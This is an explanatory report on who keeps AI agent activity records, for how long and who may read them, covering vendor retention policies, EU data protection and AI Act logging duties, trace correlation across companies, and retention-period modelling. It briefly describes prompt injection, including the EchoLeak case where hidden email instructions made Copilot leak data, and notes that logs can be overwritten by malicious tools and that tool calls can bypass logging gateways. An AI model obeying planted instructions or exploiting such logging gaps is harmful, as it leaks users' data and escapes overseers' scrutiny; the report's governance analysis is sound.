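# Who keeps the activity records of AI agents, for how long, and who may read them

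## What agent activity records are and who has an interest in them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment, often without asking a person first. An agent activity record is the stored trace of one run of an agent. It can include the agent's instructions, the text the model received and produced, calls to outside tools and their results, any human approvals, and the time of each event. Several companies usually take part in a run, and each may keep its own part of the record under its own rules and for its own length of time, so the record rarely has a single holder.

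### The loop and its trace

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can't open a web page or pay an invoice, and it has no memory of its own: the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, points out that developers have to add memory as a separate component. Software around the model does the rest. Researchers often call this software the harness, and Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe it as the layer that connects the model's output to outside action and that holds the permissions, the memory and the traces. An orchestration platform is a product or service that supplies this layer. One turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

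1. The platform assembles a request for the model. It contains standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's task, a description of the available tools, and the history of the run so far.
2. The model returns text. This may include some written-out reasoning, and it ends either in a final answer or in a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up this supplier".
3. The platform checks whether the agent has permission to make that call, perhaps asks a person to approve it, and passes it to a tool server, a service (often another company's) through which the agent reads data or acts.
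4. The tool server replies. The platform adds the reply to the history and goes back to the first step.

Each of these steps can leave a record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies store by default the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including filters and the code that parses replies. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds permission checks, uses of credentials, memory updates and network requests. In practice, according to the same paper, most agents write only a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite.

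Because the model retains nothing between calls, the platform usually resends the earlier turns with each new request. Unless the platform trims the history, a tool's reply that arrives at step 60 of a 200-step run can appear in 140 later requests. A company that logs only the requests to the model may therefore hold a copy of much of what the tools returned, even though it never had any contact with those tools.

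### Content, metadata and derived data

Content consists of the prompts, model outputs and tool results in an exchange. Metadata describes the exchange without repeating it, and includes times, account and session identifiers, the model version and the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter use). *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the EU's AI Act into a checklist for developers of hiring software, includes a question about whether to log only metadata or the full payload. The choice matters a great deal later, because metadata can show that an agent called a payment tool at 14:07 from a certain account, but generally not why. Metadata can also reveal private information, since Ezell and colleagues include location data in it, and a series of timestamps gives a fair picture of someone's working day.

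Derived data is what software produces by processing the content, such as a classifier's flag on a suspicious prompt or an agent's summary of a long history. A summary can preserve a person's details after the original text is gone, and a flag can change how long the original is kept. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run, reports that Google's Vertex AI service keeps prompt logs for 90 days for investigation when a classifier flags suspicious activity.

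### A purchasing agent pays the wrong company

An invented case helps distinguish the parties. A pump manufacturer uses a purchasing agent that runs on another company's orchestration platform. The platform calls the model through a cloud reseller rather than directly from the model's developer. The agent also uses two outside tool servers, one to search a supplier directory and one to send payments. An employee asks the agent to order 400 bearings from the usual supplier. It takes 200 steps to compare prices, check stock, fill in the order and pay. The order reaches the right supplier, but the money goes to a different company with nearly the same name.

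The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, and it wants to find the fault. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in the system itself, in the conditions around it, and in errors of observation, understanding, decision or execution. Here, the directory may have returned an outdated entry, a web page may have contained a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to redirect an agent), or the model may have picked the wrong line from a directory that listed both companies correctly. The payment receipt would look the same in each case, so telling them apart requires the directory's reply and the model's output from around the moment of choice.

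Public information about an incident is seldom detailed enough to explain why an agent acted as it did. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it, and public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could only sketch why Copilot complied. They argue that a proper diagnosis would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. The traces are imperfect evidence, because the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its answer.

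The model provider, the company that runs the model, mostly cares about misuse, such as customers using the model for scams or malware. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs for all use of its programming interface for 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. The bearings order would probably look unremarkable in such a log, because the model provider sees the purchase only as text passed along by the platform, which may contain nothing that resembles abuse.

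The unpaid supplier wants its money but starts with the least information. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an "observability gap" in which an outside party can watch an agent's behaviour but not the model calls or the account behind them, while the model's vendor can see the calls and the account but not what the agent does in the world. The paper proposes that an authority plant distinctive content where the agent will read it, then give the vendor that content and a narrow time window so that the vendor can search its logs for a match. This works only while the logs still exist, and it requires an authority with an authenticated, auditable relationship to the vendor, which a bearings supplier doesn't have. In practice the supplier will have to ask the manufacturer or a court. A full trace would show the supplier its competitors' quotes, but it may not need one. Shi and DiFranzo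 suggest that an affected third party may need only the action that involved it, the authority behind that action, the responsible organisation and a route to correction.

The employee who typed the request also has an interest in the records. If the manufacturer blames her, she will want the record that shows she named the right supplier, but a year later she may prefer that nobody can read her prompts. The AEPD accepts that a person's prompts can fall under the right of access to personal data, and it warns that logs may also contain data about people who never used the agent. *Right to History* (2026) makes the stronger claim that people who run agents on their own hardware should be entitled to a complete, tamper-evident record of every action the agents took there.

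A regulator wants a record detailed enough to investigate. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify a log of an agent's session. A 2026 amendment has also delayed the high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems in the Act's Annex III. An agent that buys pump parts would probably fall outside the high-risk class anyway, so the Act may not guarantee that a record of its activity exists.

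### Why each party might also want to hold less

The manufacturer can use the log to find its fault, but the supplier's lawyers can use the same log as proof of that fault. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls a complete log a high-value target for attackers, because it may contain the full task, intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of the agent's credentials. A detailed log of an agent's work for an employee also reveals a lot about the employee.

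Model providers have this problem on a larger scale. The AEPD warns that when one model serves many purposes, its logs collect personal information from all of them. A provider that keeps less has less to lose in a breach and less to hand over on demand. Some customers insist on zero data retention, under which the provider, with some exceptions, does not keep prompts and outputs after processing. The supplier also has reason to want the records limited, because the trace puts its prices and bank details in the hands of companies it never dealt with. The employee has an interest in deletion too, but if the records are deleted too early, she loses evidence she could use to defend herself.

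Regulators see reasons both to keep records and to limit them, as the AEPD's guidance shows. The AEPD recommends logging the information that passes through an agent's reasoning, the sources it consults and the services it uses, but also recommends a "no log" policy for shared components such as the model. These recommendations are compatible because the model component records only where a request came from and what type it was, while the organisation responsible for the task logs the content separately for each purpose. This seems sensible as privacy design, but it relies heavily on the deployer. If the manufacturer in the example never switched on its own logging, a model provider that followed the advice would have no record of the content either.

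Ezell and colleagues propose resolving the conflict by limiting how long companies keep complete logs. Companies would keep them for an initial period and extend it if an investigation requires. The initial period would be longer for agents in riskier settings, such as those with access to accounts for online purchases, which would include the purchasing agent.

### Storing, decrypting, reading and deciding on deletion

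A company can "have" a record in four senses. It may store the data on its machines, control the key that decrypts the data back into text, have both the permission and the practical means to read the text, or set the date on which the record is deleted.

Different parties can easily hold these powers. The manufacturer could rent storage from a cloud company, leave the keys with a separate key service, let two auditors read the logs through a dashboard, and have its legal department set the deletion date. The cloud company then couldn't read the logs it stores, while the auditors could read all of them without holding a key. There are also different levels of read access. The recruitment checklist includes the question of who can read, query or export logs, and someone who can export the whole file has far more access than someone who can only look up one entry.

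Under EU data protection law, the main responsibility for personal data falls on whoever decides why and how it is processed. The European Data Protection Board, which issues common guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), calls this party the controller in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. The controller decides how long to keep the data and who may have access to it, while the processor can choose such things as hardware and software. Storing data does not by itself make a company a controller, so a host that only stores an employer's encrypted files is a processor. A company that commissions market research to its own detailed instructions is a controller of the personal data involved, even if it receives only statistics.

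A customer that accepts a cloud storage service on standard, take-it-or-leave-it terms is still the controller, because it chose to use that service for its own purposes. The manufacturer therefore can't disclaim responsibility for a retention period by arguing that the platform preset it.

The roles also depend on what each party does, whatever the contract calls it, and a processor that starts to determine its own purposes becomes a controller for that part of the processing. A model provider that keeps prompts for its own misuse checks therefore looks like a controller of that copy, even if it acts as a processor for everything else. The operator of the payment server may also be a controller. The Board's guidelines treat a bank that pays out salaries as one, because the bank decides for itself which data it needs and how long to store them. The manufacturer can instruct a processor to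 delete records, but a separate controller decides for itself whether to do so. *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, from the UK's data protection regulator, counts the allocation of these roles along the supply chain among the new risks that agents bring. The GDPR also covers only personal data, so it applies to the employee's name and prompts but not to the price of a bearing.

A legal hold, which can apply under any of these arrangements, is a duty to preserve records for a dispute or an investigation. It suspends ordinary deletion of the records it covers. In American civil litigation, the duty generally begins once a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, which may be well before a court issues any order. Suppose the manufacturer deletes agent logs after 30 days, and the supplier's lawyer writes to it about a dispute on day 20. The manufacturer must then stop deleting the relevant logs.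 The platform, the reseller and the operators of the tool servers may not know about the dispute, and they will keep deleting their records on schedule until someone tells them and they have a reason to stop. A hold restricts deletion but does not by itself give anyone the means or permission to read the records.

### Who counts as a "provider" in the AI Act

In the AI Act, the word "provider" covers more than the company that runs the model. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, except for purely personal activity. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI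 agents addressed within AI Act* confirms that the general definitions cover them. According to Austria's regulator RTR, a company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system is also a provider, which the Act calls a "downstream provider". The provider of the agent and the provider of the model can therefore be separate legal entities with separate obligations, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes.

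In the bearings case, the platform's vendor could be the agent's provider if it sells the purchasing agent as a finished product. If the manufacturer built the agent itself and runs it under its own name, the manufacturer may be both provider and deployer. It would then have a system provider's logging duties if the agent were high-risk. The company that runs the model could have no duties under those rules, even if it held the most complete copy of what the agent read and wrote.

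## Which company holds which part of the record

The bearings order passes through six organisations: the manufacturer, the orchestration platform, the cloud reseller, the model provider, the supplier directory and the payment service. Suppose the directory returns two companies with nearly the same name at step 60, and the agent pays the wrong one at step 190. Several copies of the directory's reply may now exist, because the directory produced it, the platform added it to the run's history, and whoever runs the model received it again with each later request. The payment service never received the reply, only a payee, an account number and an amount, all of them valid.

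Any of these copies may be gone a month later, depending on which products the platform's engineers chose and on settings the manufacturer may never have looked at.

### What a model provider stores

OpenAI divides the data it stores for business customers into abuse monitoring logs and application state. The logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier results, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Application state is the data a feature has to store to work. How long OpenAI keeps it depends on the endpoint, the address a program uses for a particular kind of request.

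Retention varies widely between endpoints. A platform that runs its own agent loop on the chat completions endpoint leaves almost no application state, only short-lived items such as cached data and audio. The responses endpoint stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. With the agents endpoint, the application state stays until someone deletes it, but the abuse monitoring log expires after 30 days. With the conversations endpoint, both the state and the log stay until someone deletes them. The same 200 steps can therefore leave a single 30-day log or a stored history with no end date, depending on which endpoint the platform's programmers chose, probably for reasons unrelated to record keeping.

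None of these periods applies to data held by the tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. OpenAI's servers can call an MCP server for the customer, but OpenAI treats that server as a third party whose own retention policy applies to the data it receives. If the purchasing agent searched the supplier directory this way, a zero data retention agreement with OpenAI would not affect the directory's log.

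### Where the loop runs and where the tools run

Anthropic sells a ready-made agent loop called Claude Managed Agents. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service keeps the event history of each session, and the customer can fetch it in full or delete the session. The tools can run on Anthropic's machines or in a self-hosted sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer controls. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how the two sides then work together:

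1. The customer starts a session, and Anthropic places it in a queue.
2. A worker, which is a program on the customer's machines, picks up the session.
3. Claude, running at Anthropic, requests a tool call.
4. The worker carries out the call locally and sends the result back to Anthropic.

Anthropic promises in *New in Claude Managed Agents*, its announcement of this feature, that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter. The files stay there, but whatever the agent reads in them goes to Anthropic. If the purchasing agent opens a price list on the manufacturer's server, the lines it reads are sent as a tool result and become part of a transcript that persists until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes the same split for its coding agent. Repositories and secrets stay with the customer, while prompts, responses and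 tool results, including any code Claude reads, go to Anthropic.

The split also creates a second copy of the session content, which passes through the customer's worker and stays in the customer's environment. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, Anthropic can't see what happens to that copy or enforce a retention period on it. Anthropic hosts the agent's long-term memory, including earlier versions, while the worker holds a temporary copy. The worker deletes this copy when the session ends, but may leave it behind if it stops abruptly. A customer that wants to erase everything therefore has to delete both the transcript at Anthropic and the copies on its own disks. Coding agents can add another copy on an employee's laptop. Claude Code, for example, saves session transcripts there in plain text for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's documentation.

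When another company runs the loop, it may keep the main record even if the model provider retains nothing. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under which they don't store prompts or code. Cursor explains in *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a reply on its customer forum, that it still stores the session transcripts and snapshots of the virtual machines its cloud agents use, because the agents couldn't work otherwise. An agent that runs for hours needs its history stored somewhere, usually by whoever runs the loop.

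### Buying the model through a cloud company

The cloud company that bills a customer for a model may not be the company that runs it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Anthropic's models through two products. AWS runs the model on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic runs it on Claude Platform on AWS, where AWS handles authentication, access control and billing. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the data processor on Claude Platform on AWS and the cloud provider as the data processor on Bedrock. Google Cloud also offers both arrangements.

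A lawyer who wants to preserve the purchasing agent's prompts should therefore write to AWS if the platform used Bedrock, and to Anthropic if it used Claude Platform on AWS. There may be nothing to preserve, because Anthropic does not retain conversation content from its programming interface by default. The exception is the models it calls Covered Models, which include Claude Fable 5.2 and require 30 days of retention. On Bedrock, those 30 days of data stay in AWS's environment. Anthropic's documentation isn't entirely consistent, because it also lists 30 days as the standard period for all commercial users of Claude Code. A customer that needs an exact figure should take it from the contract.

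### Running the whole agent in-house

A deployer can also run the platform itself. AstraBox, a small open-source project, is designed for this, though its own documentation is the only evidence for how it works. The deployer runs the orchestration and chooses both the database that stores session records and the model service. If the deployer also runs a downloadable model on its own machines and gives the agent only internal tools, no outside company receives any part of the run. If the deployer connects AstraBox to OpenAI, OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring log by default.

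The purchasing agent can't avoid leaving copies with other companies, because the directory and the payment service belong to them. A deployer that keeps its own records is also responsible for deleting them, and deletion can fail for ordinary reasons. Coder's *Conversation Data Retention*, a feature of another agent platform, deletes old conversations after a period the operator sets, but only if a person or an automatic rule has archived them. Unarchived conversations stay in the database.

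### The order, party by party

The table below assumes that the platform, and not the model provider, calls the two tool servers.

| Party | What it sees of the order | What it stores by default | What it can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (deployer) | The employee's request, any approvals, its own purchase and payment entries, and whatever the platform displays or exports | Its business records; an agent transcript only if it exports one or runs the loop or tools itself | Its own copies, and the platform's transcript if the platform allows it |
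| Orchestration platform | Instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool replies | Usually the session transcript: until deletion in Anthropic's managed service; Cursor also stores machine snapshots | Its transcript and snapshots |
| Cloud reseller that runs the model (Bedrock) | Every request to the model and every reply | Whatever its own policy provides; 30 days for Anthropic's Covered Models | Its own copy |
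| Cloud reseller that handles access and billing (Claude Platform on AWS) | Account, access and billing data | Account and billing records | Those records, but not prompts held by Anthropic |
| Model provider, where it runs the model | Every request to the model and every reply | OpenAI: a 30-day abuse monitoring log, plus application state that varies by endpoint. Anthropic: no conversation content, or 30 days for Covered Models | Its own copies |
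| Supplier directory | The search terms and its own reply | Whatever its own policy provides | Its own log |
| Payment service | Payee, account, amount and its own confirmation | Whatever its own policy provides | Its own log, within the rules on payment records |

The platform has the fullest record, but it has gaps. Its transcript can show that the directory returned two names, but not that the directory had last checked one of them three years earlier. It also won't contain the model provider's classifier results or the phone call in which a manager approved the payment. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers retain details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, because an agent's log can miss them. In their example, a browser agent's log consists of screenshots, which may not reveal whether someone accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

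Mahale (2026) observes in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that when an agent's work spans several external services, no single party necessarily holds the whole trace. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to assemble the parts.

### Joining the parts afterwards

Software engineers have a standard way to follow a request across companies. The first service creates an identifier, each service passes it to the next, and all of them store it with their own records. W3C Trace Context is a web standard for passing the identifier, and OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting the records. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, builds on both, but notes that a record of a call doesn't necessarily identify the human objective or the authority behind it. The method also requires every service to keep the identifier and pass it on. If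 the payment service discards it, that service's log shows a payment from the manufacturer's account at 14:07 but nothing that links the payment to step 190.

Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that an investigator cannot always infer the missing link from the logs. Suppose the purchasing agent works on two orders at once, each under its own delegation, their term for a user's grant of authority to an agent. The logs record the actor, tool, time and result of six actions, but not which order each action served. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide the six actions between the two orders, or 62 if each order must have at least one. The logs would be identical in every case, so no analysis of them can identify the correct division.

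The proof is short and applies only when no field in the logs encodes the delegation. A purchase order number on the payment would be such a field, so Mahale describes the proof as a result about scope and not as a barrier. It does explain why investigators find ordinary logs disappointing.

Mishra and Sharad measured the problem in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, in which 60 to 80% of events carried a trace identifier. Grouping events by that identifier recovered a median of only 6% of a delegation's events when the agent queried several tools in parallel, and 4% when it often retried and backtracked. The median was 100% in a workflow with several cooperating agents, which they attribute to a coincidence in their set-up. Grouping by time usually captured all the events, but in the parallel case a median of 169 possible groupings fitted the same logs. The simulation was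 a deliberate stress test, so these figures don't predict error rates in real companies. But the simulated analyst had every log in one place, which the unpaid supplier's lawyer would not.

Matching by time also requires the clocks to agree. If the platform records two payments, at 14:07:10 and 14:07:13, and the payment service's clock runs four seconds slow, the service will log the second payment at 14:07:09. That is one second away from the platform's entry for the first, so an investigator who pairs the nearest times will match the wrong payments. The companies may also be timing different events. The platform records when it sent the instruction, while a bank may record when it booked the payment, perhaps the next morning.

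The damage is more permanent when companies delete their records on different dates. If the supplier complains on day 45, a model provider that keeps logs for 30 days has already deleted them. The loss is worse if the platform has also deleted its transcript, because the transcript may be the only record linking the manufacturer's session to the directory's request number and the payment reference. The directory might then keep its log for years, but no one could tell which searches were for bearings.

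Deleting data from one service doesn't delete it from another, even when the two are closely connected. Claude Tag, for example, is an agent that works inside the chat service Slack. According to Anthropic's *data lifecycle* page, deleting a Slack message doesn't remove it from a Claude Tag transcript that already includes it. Deleting the data at Anthropic doesn't remove it from Slack either.

Mahale proposes that each step carry a stable identifier for the whole run, its position in the sequence, and the identifier of the step whose output it used. An investigator could then put the steps in order without relying on anyone's clock. The numbering can't restore a deleted record, but a jump from step 59 to step 61 would show that one is missing.

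### The words "under their control" in the AI Act

Article 19(1) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate, and Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Mahale points out that Article 21(2) puts the same limit on what a provider must show an authority on request. The postponement of the Annex III rules to December 2027 covers all three provisions.

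An agent that screens the pump manufacturer's job applicants would be high-risk. If the manufacturer built the agent on the same outside platform and used it under its own name, the manufacturer would be both provider and deployer. The platform would store the transcripts, leaving open whether they are under the manufacturer's control.

The Act doesn't define control. On a narrow reading, a company controls only the logs on its own machines, and the manufacturer has no logs to keep. On a broader reading, a company also controls logs that it can retrieve and delete elsewhere. The broader reading seems better, because under the narrow one a company could avoid the duty to keep logs by renting storage. The broader reading would cover the event history in Anthropic's managed service, which the customer can fetch in full and delete. It probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs. OpenAI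 explains how approved customers can keep their content out of those logs, but not how a customer could read them.

The log-keeping rules leave a gap when the platform offers no export. The manufacturer must keep logs it can't access, so in practice it has no duty. The platform has the logs, but Articles 19 and 26 bind providers and deployers, and the platform is only a supplier to the manufacturer. If the platform deletes everything after a week, a rejected applicant may find that no log exists and that nobody has broken the rules.

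The limit is defensible because a law that ordered companies to preserve records they can't obtain would punish small deployers for their suppliers' decisions. Article 25(4) also narrows the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A careful provider would use that agreement to make sure it can export the logs. But the paragraph doesn't mention logs, and it doesn't help a deployer that only uses another company's finished system.

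Even a company that controls a log may not find it useful. Mahale finds that the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so in every other Annex III class the provider decides how much detail an authority can later demand. Since August 2026, Article 86 has given people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. The deployer owes this explanation even if its supplier holds the logs, so it may have to write one without seeing what the agent did.

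### Dividing custody by contract

Where the law doesn't say who keeps which records, contracts have to. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how to divide responsibility for log access across the AI supply chain as an unsolved problem. When one company builds on another's model, each has different information, and it isn't clear which of them should answer a request. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets. For example, the model provider's copy of the bearings run includes the platform's system prompt, which the platform may regard as its main asset.

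One option is for the deployer to keep everything. The manufacturer would need the right to export complete transcripts, including tool replies, model versions and identifiers, in a format it can read without the platform's software. The contract should bar the platform from deleting a session before the export succeeds, and the right to export should continue after the contract ends. Some products already support part of this. Anthropic offers a beta feature that sends OpenTelemetry records to a destination the customer chooses, and that destination's retention and access rules apply there.

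This would probably be enough for the bearings dispute, because the transcript contains both the directory's reply and the model's choice. But the manufacturer would hold the only full copy of the evidence against itself, so the supplier would have to trust the manufacturer, go to court, or insist in advance on an independent custodian. A small deployer may also store the files badly, and its copy is one more that an attacker could steal.

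A gateway records traffic as it passes between the agent and its tools. In the design by Mishra and Sharad, the gateway gives each delegation an identifier tied to an authenticated person or service and attaches that identifier to every tool call. It translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs, such as read, write and share, and marks any call that arrives without a delegation. In a small trial with about 70,000 events, this added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

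The design doesn't require the gateway to store prompts or tool replies. That protects privacy, but it means the gateway's records could be used to prove that the payment belonged to the employee's order, but not to find out why the agent chose the wrong company. Storing the prompts and replies could help answer that question, but the gateway's operator would then hold an archive as sensitive as the platform's. The contract would have to name the operator, limit who can read the records, list every tool the agent may use, and require all tool traffic to pass through the gateway. It should also specify whether the agent stops when the gateway fails or carries on unrecorded.

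The gateway's main weakness is that calls can bypass it. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that their system cannot detect these calls directly and can at best notice that expected calls to a tool are missing. A bypass can occur without any bad intent. If the model provider's servers call an MCP server themselves, as OpenAI's can, the call never crosses a gateway on the customer's network unless the customer has registered the gateway as the MCP server.

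The last option, which is closest to current practice, is for each company to keep its own part of the record and produce it on request. Ezell and colleagues recommend something similar for incident investigations, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and component identifiers to place each log in context. The contracts would need a common minimum retention period, a shared identifier that every party stores and passes on, and a deadline for suspending deletion after notice of a dispute. They would also need to settle the format of the records, who pays for the search, and who may request them.

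Dividing the record among several companies spreads the risk of a breach and leaves no single party in charge of the evidence, but it depends on a chain of contracts. The manufacturer deals with the platform, the platform with the reseller, and the reseller with the model provider, so a request for records may have to pass through three companies while a 30-day retention period runs out. Each contract would have to impose the same terms on the next supplier, and a large provider has little reason to change its standard terms for a pump manufacturer. Without matching terms, nobody can reconstruct the run after the shortest retention period in the chain ends.

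*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* raises the possibility of using secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several companies calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The companies might use it to count how often purchasing agents pay the wrong company. But the supplier's lawyer needs to read the directory's reply from step 60, so someone still has to keep that reply and hand it over.

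## How a retention period is chosen

Once the pump manufacturer can export its purchasing agent's transcripts, it has to decide when to delete them. To make a defensible choice, it needs to list what it wants the records for, find the legal minimum and the privacy-law maximum for each purpose, estimate how long people take to discover the harms it worries about, add time for claims, and set a separate period for each class of record. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from eight other countries, warns that software's default retention periods are often too short.

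### Purposes and legal limits

The manufacturer might want its records to fix a faulty run, trace a wrong payment, investigate a break-in, show an auditor that a manager approved a purchase, or defend itself against a claim. An engineer fixing a fault needs the whole transcript, but usually only for a week or two. An auditor may ask for the approval and the payment years later but never need the supplier directory's replies. These purposes also limit how the manufacturer may later use the records. CNIL (2024), France's data protection authority, warns that using such logs to count employees' working hours is a punishable misuse.

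The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months and for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The European Commission's *Article 26* page has the same wording for deployers, except that financial institutions keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law. If rejected job applicants typically complained after eight months, keeping a hiring agent's logs for only six would arguably not be appropriate to its purpose.

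These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The reason given in its recitals is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore run for some time with no minimum retention period. How long is hard to predict, because the vendor may have to replace the agent's model, and lawyers will probably disagree about whether that is a significant change of design. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku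 and Siddiqui, 2026) reports a median of 16.4 months between release and retirement across 22 retirements of commercial models.

Mahale points out that, because of the delay, the right to an explanation under Article 86 applies for 16 months without the duty to log the evidence for that explanation.

The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so any legal or contractual minimum has to come from another source. If the agent handles card payments, the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, may apply. It requires 12 months of logs, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' guide for IT departments, *IT Log and Record Retention Requirements*. That is twice the AI Act's minimum, and it applies whether or not an AI made the payment.

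Privacy law, by contrast, limits retention. *The principle of retention limitation*, from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), quotes the GDPR's rule that a company may keep personal data in identifiable form for "no longer than is necessary" for its purposes. The GDPR's recitals add that the period should be a strict minimum and that the controller should set time limits for erasure or periodic review. But the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held* confirms that the GDPR doesn't specify periods for different types of data. A company therefore has to list its purposes first and derive its maximum period from them.

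Some regulators suggest specific retention periods. CNIL recommends keeping logs for a rolling period of six months to a year, with exceptions for legal duties, litigation, internal control and an identified need to analyse incidents. A French company with a high-risk agent would therefore usually choose a period between the AI Act's six months and CNIL's one year.

CNIL's recommendation is about ordinary logs, which show who changed which record and when. CNIL advises companies to log a reference to the data rather than duplicate it. An agent's transcript duplicates data because it contains whatever the tools returned. A year may therefore be too long to keep a transcript that includes a copy of a file, even if it is reasonable for a log entry showing that a user opened the file.

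Both articles of the AI Act let other laws, "in particular" data protection law, change the six-month period. But a company that cites storage limitation to delete logs earlier seems to have a weak argument, because storage limitation depends on what is necessary, and a legal duty to keep a log for six months makes keeping it necessary.

### How late people discover harm

Within the legal limits, the choice depends mostly on discovery delay, the time between an error and its discovery. Suppose the delay averages 60 days and follows an exponential distribution, so that an unnoticed error is equally likely to be discovered the next day whatever its age. The share of errors discovered within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/60). Under these assumptions, about 39% of errors are discovered while their records still exist if records are kept for 30 days, 78% if they are kept for 90 days and 95% if they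 are kept for 180 days. Extending the period from 180 days to a year adds less than five percentage points.

If the manufacturer needs ten days after discovery to reach the companies that hold the other copies, their 30-day logs are only as useful as 20-day logs, and the share falls from 39% to 28%.

The measured delay in discovering harm varies widely with the kind of harm. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises break-ins that Google's security consultancy Mandiant investigated in 2025. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall, but the median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, an article on IBM's annual survey, gives a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. IBM surveyed 602 organisations that had an incident between March 2025 and February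 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

Fraud may be a closer comparison for an agent that spends money. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of fraud within organisations. The median scheme lasted 12 months, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*.

The next table uses these figures to estimate the share of incidents that a log would still cover when they are discovered. The percentages are rough because they are based on an assumed exponential distribution in every row.

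| Kind of harm | Delay | Caught by 30 days of records | Caught by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | Mean 60 days | 39% | 95% |
| All break-ins (Kutscher) | Median 14 days | 77% | Over 99% |
| Espionage (Kutscher) | Median 122 days | 16% | 64% |
| Data breaches (SecureWorld) | Mean 183 days | 15% | 63% |
| Fraud within organisations (Porte Brown) | Median 12 months | 6% | 29% |

The fraud data fit the assumption fairly well. An exponential distribution with a median of 12 months would put 29% of schemes under six months and 3% over five years. The real shares were about 33% and 5%, so the real durations are more spread out at both ends. All of these figures exclude incidents that nobody discovered.

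When a harm goes on for months, a short retention period also deletes the most useful records first, because they show how the harm began. Kutscher describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days. A company with 90 days of logs could see what the intruders had done recently, but not how they got in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an incident can take up to 18 months to discover.

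An agent's ordinary mistakes may surface faster than any of these, because an agent that pays the wrong company by accident doesn't usually try to hide it. But the exponential curve can be wrong here too, since it makes the first day the most likely day of discovery. If the bearings supplier gives its customers 30 days to pay, it has no reason to complain before day 31. A 30-day log would then cover none of these errors, instead of the 39% the curve gives. The manufacturer knows its suppliers' payment terms, which are probably a better guide than a published average.

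### What one more day of storage is worth

A simple rule is to keep a record while the expected value of needing it exceeds the storage cost plus the expected harm of exposure. To apply it to one run of the purchasing agent, assume that one run in 1,000 goes wrong in a way that someone later investigates, that the record is then worth €5,000 to the investigation, and that discovery follows the 60-day curve. The expected value of holding the record on day t is:

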